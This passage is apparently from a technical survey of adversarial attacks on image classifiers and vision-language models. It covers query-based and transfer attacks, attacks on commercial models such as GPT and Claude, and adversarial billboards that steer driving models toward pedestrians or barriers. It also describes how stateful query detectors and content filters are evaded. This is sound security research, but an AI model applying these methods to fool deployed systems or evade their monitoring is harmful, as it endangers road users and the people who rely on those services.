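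Those figures are for untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.05. Under the same conditions, the attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3 and 31 on VGG-16, another image network, and it failed on at most 0.3% of images. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the network misclassified at least half of the images with only the initial stripes added. The 197 queries are not comparable to the 11,550 that NES needed on Inception-v3, because NES had to produce a particular label. The attack is less effective under an L2 budget. With a budget of 5, it averaged 1,100 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 7.1% of images.

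Random search can also succeed where gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained against L∞ perturbations, using an L2 budget of 2. Gradient-based PGD with 100 restarts left the classifier with 59.8% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses random search, left it with 16.7%.

An attacker can save more queries by using their data than by improving the search. In one comparison by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack averaged 2,317 queries. The average fell to 117 when they first tried perturbations prepared on four surrogate models and ran Square Attack only on the images where those failed.

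### Attacks that use only the label

Most small changes to an image don't change the label the model gives it, so an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from them. The label is informative only near the boundary between two labels, where a small change can flip it. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies and gradually move it towards the original.

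*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such attack to work on ImageNet. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the model misclassifies, and a targeted one starts from any image with the target label. At each step the attacker moves the image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original image constant, then moves it slightly closer to the original. The attacker keeps the new image if the model still makes the desired error, and otherwise goes back and tries another direction.

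The attacker adjusts the step sizes based on the results. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attacker shortens them. The attack ends when it can get no closer to the original.

The Boundary Attack's perturbations are about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, they were smaller than Carlini and Wagner's and slightly larger than DeepFool's. Defensive distillation, which hides gradients, barely affected the Boundary Attack's perturbations. However, running the attack to the end on ResNet-50 took 1.2 million queries per image on average, while DeepFool took 7 forward and 37 backward passes. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly recognise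 a cat in the image, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

The Boundary Attack discards every move that loses the wrong label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those failures as information. Their attack first draws a line from the misclassified image to the original and finds the boundary on it by repeated halving, which takes about 26 queries for a 224-by-224 image. At the boundary, it tries B small random perturbations and estimates the gradient's direction:

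$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small step, and φ is +1 if the model makes the desired error and −1 if it doesn't. The sum points towards the side of the boundary where the model makes that error. Away from the boundary, every φ would be the same and the sum would be noise. The attacker then takes a long step in the estimated direction, halves the step until the model makes the desired error again, and searches again along the line to the original to return to the boundary. B starts at 100 and grows during the attack.

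Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original after a fixed number of queries. For comparison, changing every pixel value by one brightness step gives a distance of 1.52.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
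| Any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| A chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| A chosen label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

After 5,000 queries, an untargeted HopSkipJump attack needs a change equivalent to one and a half brightness steps per value. The targeted version still needs the equivalent of seven steps per value after 20,000 queries.

Targeted attacks remained difficult in September 2026, when Yuan, Shen and colleagues published *GuidedRay*, which concentrates on finding a good starting direction. The attack considers only perturbations that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so the attacker has to choose which values to raise and which to lower, then find the smallest amount that works. The attacker takes this pattern from a photograph of the target class, raising each value that is higher in the photograph than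 in the original image and lowering the rest. On ImageNet, 10.1% of such patterns reached the target label at some strength, compared with 0.5% of patterns taken from photographs of other classes. The attacker tests each pattern with one query and, if it fails, makes a new one from a rotated, cropped, recoloured or noisy version of the photograph. Once a pattern works, the attacker flips blocks of it and keeps the flips that reduce the amount needed to reach the target label.

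On 1,000 ImageNet images and a DenseNet-121 network, with an L∞ budget of 0.2, GuidedRay reached the chosen label for 24.6% of images within 1,000 queries and 40.2% within 5,000. HopSkipJump's rates were 18.3% and 35.5%. These are weak results for the attacker, because a budget of 0.2 is 51 brightness steps, four times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed. But the attacker had only one photograph of the target class. With 30, the success rate at 5,000 queries was 77.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, adversarial training cut GuidedRay's success rate from 81.0% to 5.7%.

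### When extra scores don't help

The full set of scores includes the top-k scores, which in turn reveal the label, so one might expect attacks to succeed most often with all the scores and least often with only the label. Suya and colleagues tested the middle case with targeted attacks, a limit of 100,000 queries and an interface that returned the top label and its score.

The existing attack for this setting was the top-score version of NES. Suya and colleagues built a second by adapting Square Attack to start from an image of the target class and gradually approach the original. Square Attack did badly with NES's rule for deciding when to move closer, so they replaced that rule with a threshold that halves after ten failed attempts in a row. The new attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, and it succeeded on over 30% of images. But SignFlip, an older attack that uses only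 the label, beat it over most of the range of query counts.

The extra score can't have made the task harder, because the attacker can ignore it and run SignFlip. SignFlip's success rate is therefore a minimum for what a top-k attacker can achieve, yet both attacks designed for that attacker did worse over most of the range. Ranking attackers by how much information they have gives the right order for the best possible attack in each setting. But experiments measure only the best attacks found so far, and researchers have put much less effort into top-k attacks than into the settings on either side. Tests against top-k attackers should therefore include label-only attacks, or the model may look safer than it is.

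Top-k attacks can probably be improved a lot. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that see all scores succeed nearly 100% of the time. The gap matters mainly for targeted attacks. An untargeted attacker usually needs only the correct label's score, which stays at the top of the reply until the attack succeeds, so most full-score attacks work unchanged.

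### Prices and rate limits

A service can make queries expensive or slow. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its models after the first 2,500, which were free. A year later, Chen and colleagues reported that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. The table applies that price and that limit to the experiments above, ignoring the free queries. Costs are for one image.

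| Method | Reply | Goal | Network and budget | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, one gradient | All scores | Either | 224 by 224 pixels | 301,056 | $723 | 2.8 hours |
| NES | All scores | Chosen label | Inception-v3, L∞ 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | $28 | 6 minutes |
| NES | Top score | Chosen label | Inception-v3, L∞ 0.05 | 49,624 (median) | $119 | 28 minutes |
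| NES | Label | Chosen label | Inception-v3, L∞ 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) | $6,480 | 25 hours |
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | ResNet-50, L∞ 0.05 | 73 (mean) | $0.18 | 2 seconds |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Any wrong label | ResNet-50, smallest L2 | 1.2 million (mean) | $2,880 | 11 hours |
| GuidedRay | Label | Chosen label | DenseNet-121, L∞ 0.2 | 5,000 (limit) | $12 | 3 minutes |

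Prices and limits like these would discourage someone who wants thousands of adversarial images, but they would deter few people with a serious reason to alter a single image. Withholding the scores helped a great deal against NES, but better label-only attacks have since weakened that protection. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that they need 10 to 1,000 times fewer queries than the original Boundary Attack.

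Counting queries also gives them all the same weight, although some may set the attacker back more than others. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter might lose an account each time the filter catches it, while harmless uploads have almost no consequences. *Rewriting the Budget* adapts decision-based attacks to minimise the total penalty, whatever the ratio between the penalties for the two kinds of query.

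### Watching for repeated queries

Query attacks submit many nearly identical images. When Ilyas and colleagues estimated a gradient, they typically changed each pixel value by about a quarter of a brightness step. Ordinary users seldom submit hundreds of such images, so a service can look for this pattern even if each image seems harmless.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this defence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It is "stateful" because the service remembers earlier queries. In the usual design, as described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the service reduces each query to a compact set of features, compares them with those of stored queries, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In the 2019 design, a neural network computes the features,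 and the service measures how close a query is to its nearest neighbours among earlier queries from the same account.

An attacker can get around checks on individual accounts by opening several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore uses one store for all users. It turns each image into a set of short codes, called hashes, that it can look up quickly. In tests, Blacklight cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%.

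Those tests mostly used attacks that didn't disguise their queries. The 2019 paper had already considered attackers who make their queries look less alike, which it calls query blinding, and reported that its defence still worked. Later attacks were more successful. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes adaptive attacks that adjust the direction and size of their perturbations to stay under the similarity threshold, and *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Spacing queries further apart does make the attacker's estimate of the local gradient less accurate.

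The defender can't just tighten the threshold, because harmless images can also be similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which both the 2019 design and Blacklight may flag. Another defence it discusses looks for runs of queries on which the model's two highest probabilities are almost equal, since decision-based attacks mostly query near a boundary. But by the time the service notices such a run, the attacker is probably close to a working adversarial example.

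All of these detectors depend on the attacker sending many related queries, so they cannot detect an attacker who prepares the image on another model and submits it once.

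## Attacks prepared on a different model

In a transfer attack, the attacker gets a surrogate model similar to the target, uses the surrogate's gradients to make an adversarial example, and sends that example to the target.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker who has no suitable model can train one. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the target's labels and has no large dataset. Their method works as follows:

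1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and choose an architecture that suits the task.
2. Ask the target to label the inputs, and train the surrogate on those labels.
3. Make a new input from each existing one, using the surrogate's gradient.
4. Add the new inputs to the set and repeat from step 2.

The rule for making a new input is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_y(x)\big)$$

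where y is the label that the target gave x, F_y is the surrogate's score for that label and λ is the step size. This spends the queries along directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, where an accurate copy needs the most labels. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn. A surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate, but its boundaries between labels must lie close to the target's.

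The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 queries after six rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduces the number of queries by adding only a fixed number of randomly selected new inputs per round after the first few rounds. If the attacker starts with the same 100 images, doubles the set three times and then adds 400 inputs in each of three more rounds, the total is 2,000.

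Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers that three companies' online services had trained automatically. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The researchers knew nothing about the classifiers' architectures, and for Amazon and Google their surrogates were simple logistic regressions. However, the companies had created these classifiers for the researchers' own accounts, so no one else relied on them.

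The attack uses only the surrogate's gradients, so it also got past defences that had made the target's gradients hard to use, and the target doesn't need gradients at all. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* lists decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the models this method has fooled.

Suya and colleagues report that the method fails on complex image-classification tasks. Newer ways of copying a model can require a very large number of queries, and one that they cite uses at least four million for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

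### Public models and ensembles

Attackers can often download a surrogate instead of training one. The main difficulty is then overfitting. PGD finds whatever raises the surrogate's loss, including weaknesses that no other model has. One remedy is to attack several surrogates together:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(f_m(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Here f₁ to f_M are the surrogates. As with averaging over inputs, the perturbation can't rely on the oddities of any one of them.

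*Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) measured the gain from using more than one model in a small CIFAR-10 experiment with GoogLeNet as the target. PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 succeeded 93% of the time, those made on a DenseNet-161 91%, and those made on both together 96%. Examples made on one small network trained to imitate both succeeded 95% of the time, and producing 10,000 of them took 33 seconds, compared with 200 seconds for the ensemble. These rates are high partly because the perturbations were large, about 25 brightness steps per value on average. The 95% is also the result for the best of several imitators, and an attacker who couldn't query the target wouldn't have known which one to use.

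### Other ways to avoid overfitting

Three other techniques change the gradient that the attacker follows at each step.

Momentum adds past gradients to the current one:

$$g_{t+1} = \gamma\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t+\alpha\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The constant γ sets how much of the direction from past steps to keep. Directions that recur from step to step accumulate, while those that appear only once fade. When γ is zero, there is no momentum and the update is ordinary PGD.

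With random input changes, the attacker computes the gradient on a resized, shifted or cropped copy of the image, or averages it over several copies, instead of using the gradient at the original image. This removes perturbations that depend on exactly where the surrogate places its filters, so the remaining directions are less specific to one network.

Some attacks keep the same update rule but compute the gradient of a loss on internal features instead of the loss on the final label. The attacker pushes the values in one of the network's middle layers away from those of the original image or towards those of another. Suya and colleagues explain that middle layers may represent images more generically than the final layer, so different networks may have more in common there.

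The attacker can also aim for a more confident error. An example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's, because the two boundaries differ. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the constant κ controls how far past the surrogate's boundary the example should go. Attacks that maximise the loss within a fixed budget keep pushing past the boundary without needing such a setting.

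### Running time and when to stop

These techniques take different amounts of computing time, but researchers usually hide the difference by giving every attack the same number of iterations. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 in two ways, first with 100 iterations each and then with 30 minutes for each batch of images. With equal iterations, an attack called SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random input changes. With equal time, MIDI-FGSM did better because it runs nearly twice as fast. A third attack, Admix-FGSM, performed about as well as MIDI-FGSM with equal iterations but far worse with equal time.

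Time is usually a better measure than the number of iterations, because an attacker working on their own computer has no reason to stop at a set number. When Suya and colleagues let MIDI-FGSM run longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished before Admix-FGSM had completed 40 iterations.

It is harder for the attacker to know when to stop iterating. The examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, long before success on the target levelled off, so stopping at the first local success is too early. Waiting until the surrogate's loss settles can be too late. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten iterations while the surrogate's loss kept rising, and an attacker without feedback from the target can't see that peak.

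### Why perturbations transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed transfer by treating the target's loss as linear near the input. If the attacker takes a step of L2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2\,\cos\theta$$

where g is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The length of g measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and cos θ measures how well the surrogate stands in for it.

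The surrogate's gradient doesn't have to be very similar to the target's. In the linear stop-sign example, a perturbation of L2 length 1.52 along the target's exact gradient lowered the score by 5.9. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's (78 degrees apart), a perturbation of the same length along it lowers the score by about 1.2, and confidence falls from 95% to 85%. The attacker needs about five times the length to lower the score by 5.9, but a drop of 1.2 is still almost 80 times the typical effect of a random direction.

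The results from Mądry's group, given earlier, show how much the surrogate matters. Examples made on another PGD-trained copy fooled their PGD-trained network far more often than examples made on an ordinarily trained copy, although the target was equally vulnerable in both tests.

Demontis and colleagues identify two main factors, the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. A complex surrogate's loss has many small peaks whose positions depend on its training data, so an attack that climbs one of them may not fool even the same kind of model trained on different data. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, so an attack on it is more likely to work on other models. The paper's experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks, supported this.

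Later work is mostly consistent with this. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports that its attack transferred better from ResNet-18 than from the much deeper ResNet-101 to several targets, including ResNet-50 and the transformer-based Swin. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 networks and found that adversarially trained surrogates consistently produced more transferable examples than ordinarily trained surrogates did. Demontis and colleagues would predict this if adversarial training smooths the loss, although the paper attributes the effect to the features that such networks learn. Either way, a developer who publishes a robust model may give attackers a better surrogate.

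Many researchers explain transfer by saying that models trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) cites several papers that found intersecting boundaries, and Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the target's. This doesn't explain why separately trained models end up with similar boundaries.

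Adversarial examples may transfer because models share features. Image models seem to rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but that people don't use. Two models trained on similar data may learn the same patterns even if they are built differently, and a perturbation that adds one of these patterns would then mislead both. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended strongly on how the two detectors were related, including whether they shared an architecture, pretraining or training data. This is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence is correlational, and detectors that share one of these properties often share others.

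Some transferable perturbations contain features that people also use to recognize images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), an image altered to match the idea of Elon Musk smoking contained a faint figure holding a cigarette and readable fragments of the words "Elon", "is" and "smoke". The attack used public CLIP models, which encode images and text as comparable lists of numbers.

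### Why a chosen label transfers less easily

Two models that both classify an image correctly may differ in which wrong labels are close to it, which matters most to an attacker who wants a particular wrong label. For example, a change that pushes an image of a stop sign towards "Speed Limit 45" on the surrogate may cause the target model to classify it as "yield". An untargeted attack would then succeed, but a targeted one would fail.

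An untargeted attack needs the models to have similar gradients for the stop-sign score, and a targeted attack also needs them to have similar gradients for the speed-limit-sign score. Suya and colleagues found that, with a large enough budget, almost all untargeted attacks on ordinary models succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so they recommend targeted attacks as a more informative test.

### Partial knowledge of the target

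For gray-box attackers, the useful question is how each piece of knowledge about the target helps them build a surrogate.

An attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights can train a surrogate with the same architecture. Even knowing the family of models helps, according to Suya and colleagues, especially if the attacker's data resemble the target's. A surrogate trained on data from the same distribution is likely to learn similar features. In malware detection, the attacker may also need to know which features the system extracts from a program before classifying it.

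An attacker who has the weights but not the training data needs no surrogate and is effectively a white-box attacker for evasion. Sources also differ on the boundary between gray-box and black-box attacks. Demontis and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the features and collects data, ideally from the target's own distribution, while NIST lists access to such data as a common gray-box assumption.

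Another intermediate case arises when developers start from a public pretrained model and train it further on their own data, as many do. An attacker who guesses the starting model has a model similar to the target without seeing the target's final weights. The deepfake study found a strong association between shared pretraining and transfer. It also cites earlier evidence that attacks on a pretrained image encoder can still work on models built from it.

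Attacks succeed less often as the surrogate's training data differ more from the target's. Suya and colleagues report that attacks do better when the two datasets partly overlap than when they don't overlap at all, and that removing a high overlap can greatly reduce success. The label sets may also differ. A surrogate trained on ImageNet has no label for a tumour, so an attacker targeting a medical classifier has to match labels approximately or use a loss on internal features. Too little data also produces a poor surrogate, and Suya and colleagues asked researchers to test how success changes with the amount available.

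### Adding queries to a transfer attack

Hybrid attacks use both a surrogate and queries to the target. Some use the surrogate so that they need fewer queries. They can start a query attack from an example that already fools the surrogate, or use the surrogate's gradients to choose which directions to test. Others use the queries to improve the surrogates, by training them further on the target's answers, giving more weight to the ensemble members that best match the target, or selecting the single best one.

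The simplest way to combine surrogates with queries can work best. An attack called ODS-RGF, which takes its search directions from surrogates, averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded 97.7% of the time. With the same four surrogates, Suya and colleagues' hybrid version of Square Attack, described earlier, averaged 117 queries and always succeeded. That is about a twentieth of what Square Attack needed alone, so if the images where transfer failed were about as hard as average, only around 5% of the images needed the query attack.

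### Commercial vision-language models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, which makes those models natural targets for transfer attacks. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. Their method, M-Attack-V2, is designed to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. These models don't choose from a fixed list of labels, so the loss compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that an image encoder produces. The attacker changes the source image until its embeddings from four public CLIP encoders are close to those of the target picture.

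An earlier version, M-Attack, compared one random crop of each picture per step. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive crops were almost at right angles, even when the crops overlapped heavily. They attribute this partly to the way vision transformers divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so that a small shift changes the contents of every patch. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradient over K crops. If the gradients have variance σ² and the crop-specific parts have an average correlation ρ, the variance of the average is at most

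$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops and no correlation, the variance falls to a tenth. M-Attack-V2 also adds momentum and uses two extra pictures similar to the target, so that the perturbation doesn't fit a single embedding too closely.

The main test used 100 pairs of pictures, 300 steps and an L∞ budget of 16/255. GPT-6.1 Sol scored how closely each response matched the target picture, with a threshold of 0.3 for success. The table gives success rates for that budget and 100 pairs unless stated otherwise.

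| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | V2, 1,000 pairs | V2, two more surrogates | V2, budget 8/255 | V2, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 73% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 75% | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 83% | 49% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | 99% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 57% |
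| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 99% | 69% | 20% |

The method behind these targeted attacks sends no queries while making the image, but its design did involve queries, because Zhao and colleagues chose the four surrogates partly by testing combinations on older commercial models. The two extra surrogates, which are not CLIP models, raised success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points. AttackVLM, an older method that uses one surrogate, succeeded at most 5% of the time on any of the six models.

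The threshold for success is lenient. When Zhao and colleagues required a response to match every keyword that people had written for the target picture, the rate fell to 20% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The results from 100 pairs are also noisy: in the comparison of budgets, the rate for GPT-6 Luna at 16/255 was 58% instead of 76%. The 1,000-pair figures are more reliable, and lower for all five models in that test.

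Removing the averaged crops lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. Removing momentum lowered it to 46% on GPT-6 Luna but raised it to 70% on GPT-6 Astra, so momentum helps less consistently.

Processing an image before it reaches the model can make these attacks less effective. In tests on older models, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o after JPEG compression. Adding noise to the image and then removing the noise with an image-generating model cut the rate to 72% at a mild setting and 7% at a strong one, which comes close to redrawing the picture.

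The attack in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* worked even when the researchers showed commercial models the original and altered pictures side by side. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking said the two pictures showed different people. When asked which picture was manipulated, the models correctly picked the altered one because of its visible noise, but still did not connect it with the original.

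### Driving models

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that interpret a road scene and recommend what the car should do. The models have different image encoders, language models and ways of connecting the two. In the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers put an adversarial picture on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk or on a billboard beside a highway. The crosswalk picture was meant to make the model recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed, and the highway picture was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

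They made each picture by querying one model about 6,000 times with NES, the gradient-estimation method described earlier, and then showed it unchanged to the other two. The queried model served as the surrogate, although they never used its actual gradients. The table gives the success rates, with the crosswalk first and the highway second.

| Picture made on | Shown to Dolphins | Shown to OmniDrive | Shown to LeapVAD |
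|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% / 78.3% | 58.3% / 61.7% | 62.1% / 65.4% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% / 64.2% | 84.4% / 85.7% | 68.5% / 70.8% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% / 68.1% | 72.1% / 74.3% | 71.7% / 73.9% |

Every picture worked more than half the time on models it was not made for, so a driver isn't reliably protected when an attacker doesn't know which model the car uses. But each result comes from only five simulated runs, and the simulator leaves out much of what a real camera would record.

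Fernandez and colleagues conclude that shared image encoders drive the transfer, because they found stronger transfer between Dolphins and LeapVAD, both of which they class as CLIP-based. The raw success rates don't support this. LeapVAD's picture worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, and OmniDrive's picture worked better on LeapVAD than Dolphins' picture did. The paper bases its conclusion on transfer rates, which it defines as success on the new model divided by success on the model used to make the picture. By that definition, LeapVAD's picture has a transfer rate to OmniDrive of about 1.01 at the crosswalk, but the paper gives 0.85.

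## Changes too small for people to notice

Attackers who want to stay hidden limit the norm of a perturbation because they can't include human eyesight in an optimisation problem. It is safe to assume that people won't notice a change within the smallest limits. With larger limits, such as 8/255 or 16/255, whether people notice depends heavily on the picture and the pattern of the change.

### Where norms and eyesight disagree

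Goodfellow and colleagues chose the L∞ norm because digital devices round off changes below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, since people also respond to the number of pixels that change, which L∞ does not measure.

The L2 norm takes into account how many values change, but an attacker can trade many small changes for a few large ones and keep the norm about the same. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. Turning a black 7-by-7-pixel square white changes 147 values by 1 and gives √147, or about 12.1.

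| Change to a 224-by-224 colour image | L0 | L2 | L∞ | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower each value by 8/255 in a speckled pattern | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 | Faint grain, if anything |
| Raise every value by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 | A slightly brighter picture |
| Turn a black 7-by-7 square white | 147 | 12.1 | 1 | A white square |
| Shift a half-black, half-white picture sideways by one pixel | 672 | 25.9 | 1 | Hardly any difference |

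The speckled pattern and the uniform brightening look different but have identical norms, so any limit on these norms allows both or neither. The shift has the largest L2 length in the table. If the left half of the picture is black and the right half white, moving the boundary by one column flips 224 pixels, or 672 values, from one extreme to the other. Photographs contain many edges, so even a slight shift can exceed the usual limits. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about shifts and rotations, and adds that removing a few important edges can greatly change what people see even when the norm of the change is small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) likewise states that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

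Handwritten digits give a case where L∞ matches human perception better than L2. Goodfellow's slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) show a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.25, the FGSM budget mentioned earlier, gives an L2 distance of 7, but people can still read the digit. The 7 is therefore closer in L2 to the 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. The L∞ norm gives the right order, with a distance of 0.25 to the noisy copy and 0.996 to the 9.

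### Distances modelled on perception

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from a true perceptual distance, which measures how different two images look to people. People can't tell the images apart when this distance is below some threshold, which may vary from image to image. Researchers would like to limit this distance, but nobody can compute it efficiently, so they use approximations.

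An older approximation, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small matching regions, and gives identical images a score of 1. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) replaced the norm limit with a limit on SSIM. Their attack broke adversarially trained classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded about as often as an established attack, or more often, and its images looked better.

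Laidlaw and colleagues used a newer measure called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares what a neural network computes from the two images:

1. Run each image through an image-recognition network and record the values in its internal layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the values to length 1, so that the pattern counts and the overall strength doesn't.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of the number of positions in it, so that large layers don't dominate.
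4. Join the results into one long list, φ(x), and measure the distance between the two lists:

$$d(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2$$

The original LPIPS also gives each feature a weight learned from human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because earlier work had found that the distance matched human judgements well without them. In their own online study, the unweighted distance tracked people's judgements across all seven kinds of perturbation tested, including recolouring and spatial distortion.

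An attacker can limit this distance in place of a norm. One of the paper's two attacks maximises

$$L\big(f(x'),y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the altered image x′ stays within the allowed distance ε and grows once x′ goes beyond it. The attacker adjusts λ much as the Carlini-Wagner attack adjusts c.

Limiting attacks by LPIPS is mainly useful for defence. A network trained only on L∞ attacks may have little protection against an attacker who bends or recolours the image. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes with five kinds of attack, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. Accuracy was 0.5% after training on L∞ attacks, 12.3% after training on L2 attacks, and 32.5% after training on LPIPS-limited attacks, although the LPIPS training used none of the five. The protection is still weak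 against an attacker who also uses LPIPS. The paper's strongest attack cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier tested to 2.4%.

LPIPS also inherits its network's vulnerability to small perturbations. *R-LPIPS* (2023) finds perturbations with an L∞ norm of at most 0.05 that produce a large LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) finds that changes people can't see often reverse which of two variants a metric rates as closer to a reference picture. Someone who optimises against such a metric may therefore end up exploiting its errors.

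A low score also doesn't prove that people will miss the change. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at a pixel budget of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. It does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible. The standard deviation at 8/255 was 0.07, so the same budget produced very different distances on different images.

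Researchers haven't settled on one measure of how noticeable a change is. Dai's doctoral thesis, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images* (2026), cites a large human evaluation in which a different metric, most apparent distortion, came closest to people's ratings. Dai also describes attacks that exploit known limits of eyesight. For example, people are more sensitive to changes in smooth areas, such as sky, than in textured ones, so some attackers put most of the perturbation in textured areas.

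### How often people spot the change

Researchers have asked people which of two side-by-side images is altered, whether an image shown alone looks altered, and what an image shows. The second question matters most to someone who uploads an altered photograph, because viewers seldom have the original for comparison.

People can miss a well-placed change even when they see the clean and altered images side by side, which makes the change easiest to find. *IAP* (2025) showed 28 people with a machine-learning background 20 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one altered in a small region, and let them answer that both looked clean. Participants picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time for the paper's own method, which chooses the region and the perturbation to be hard to see, and 94.5% of the time for an older method.

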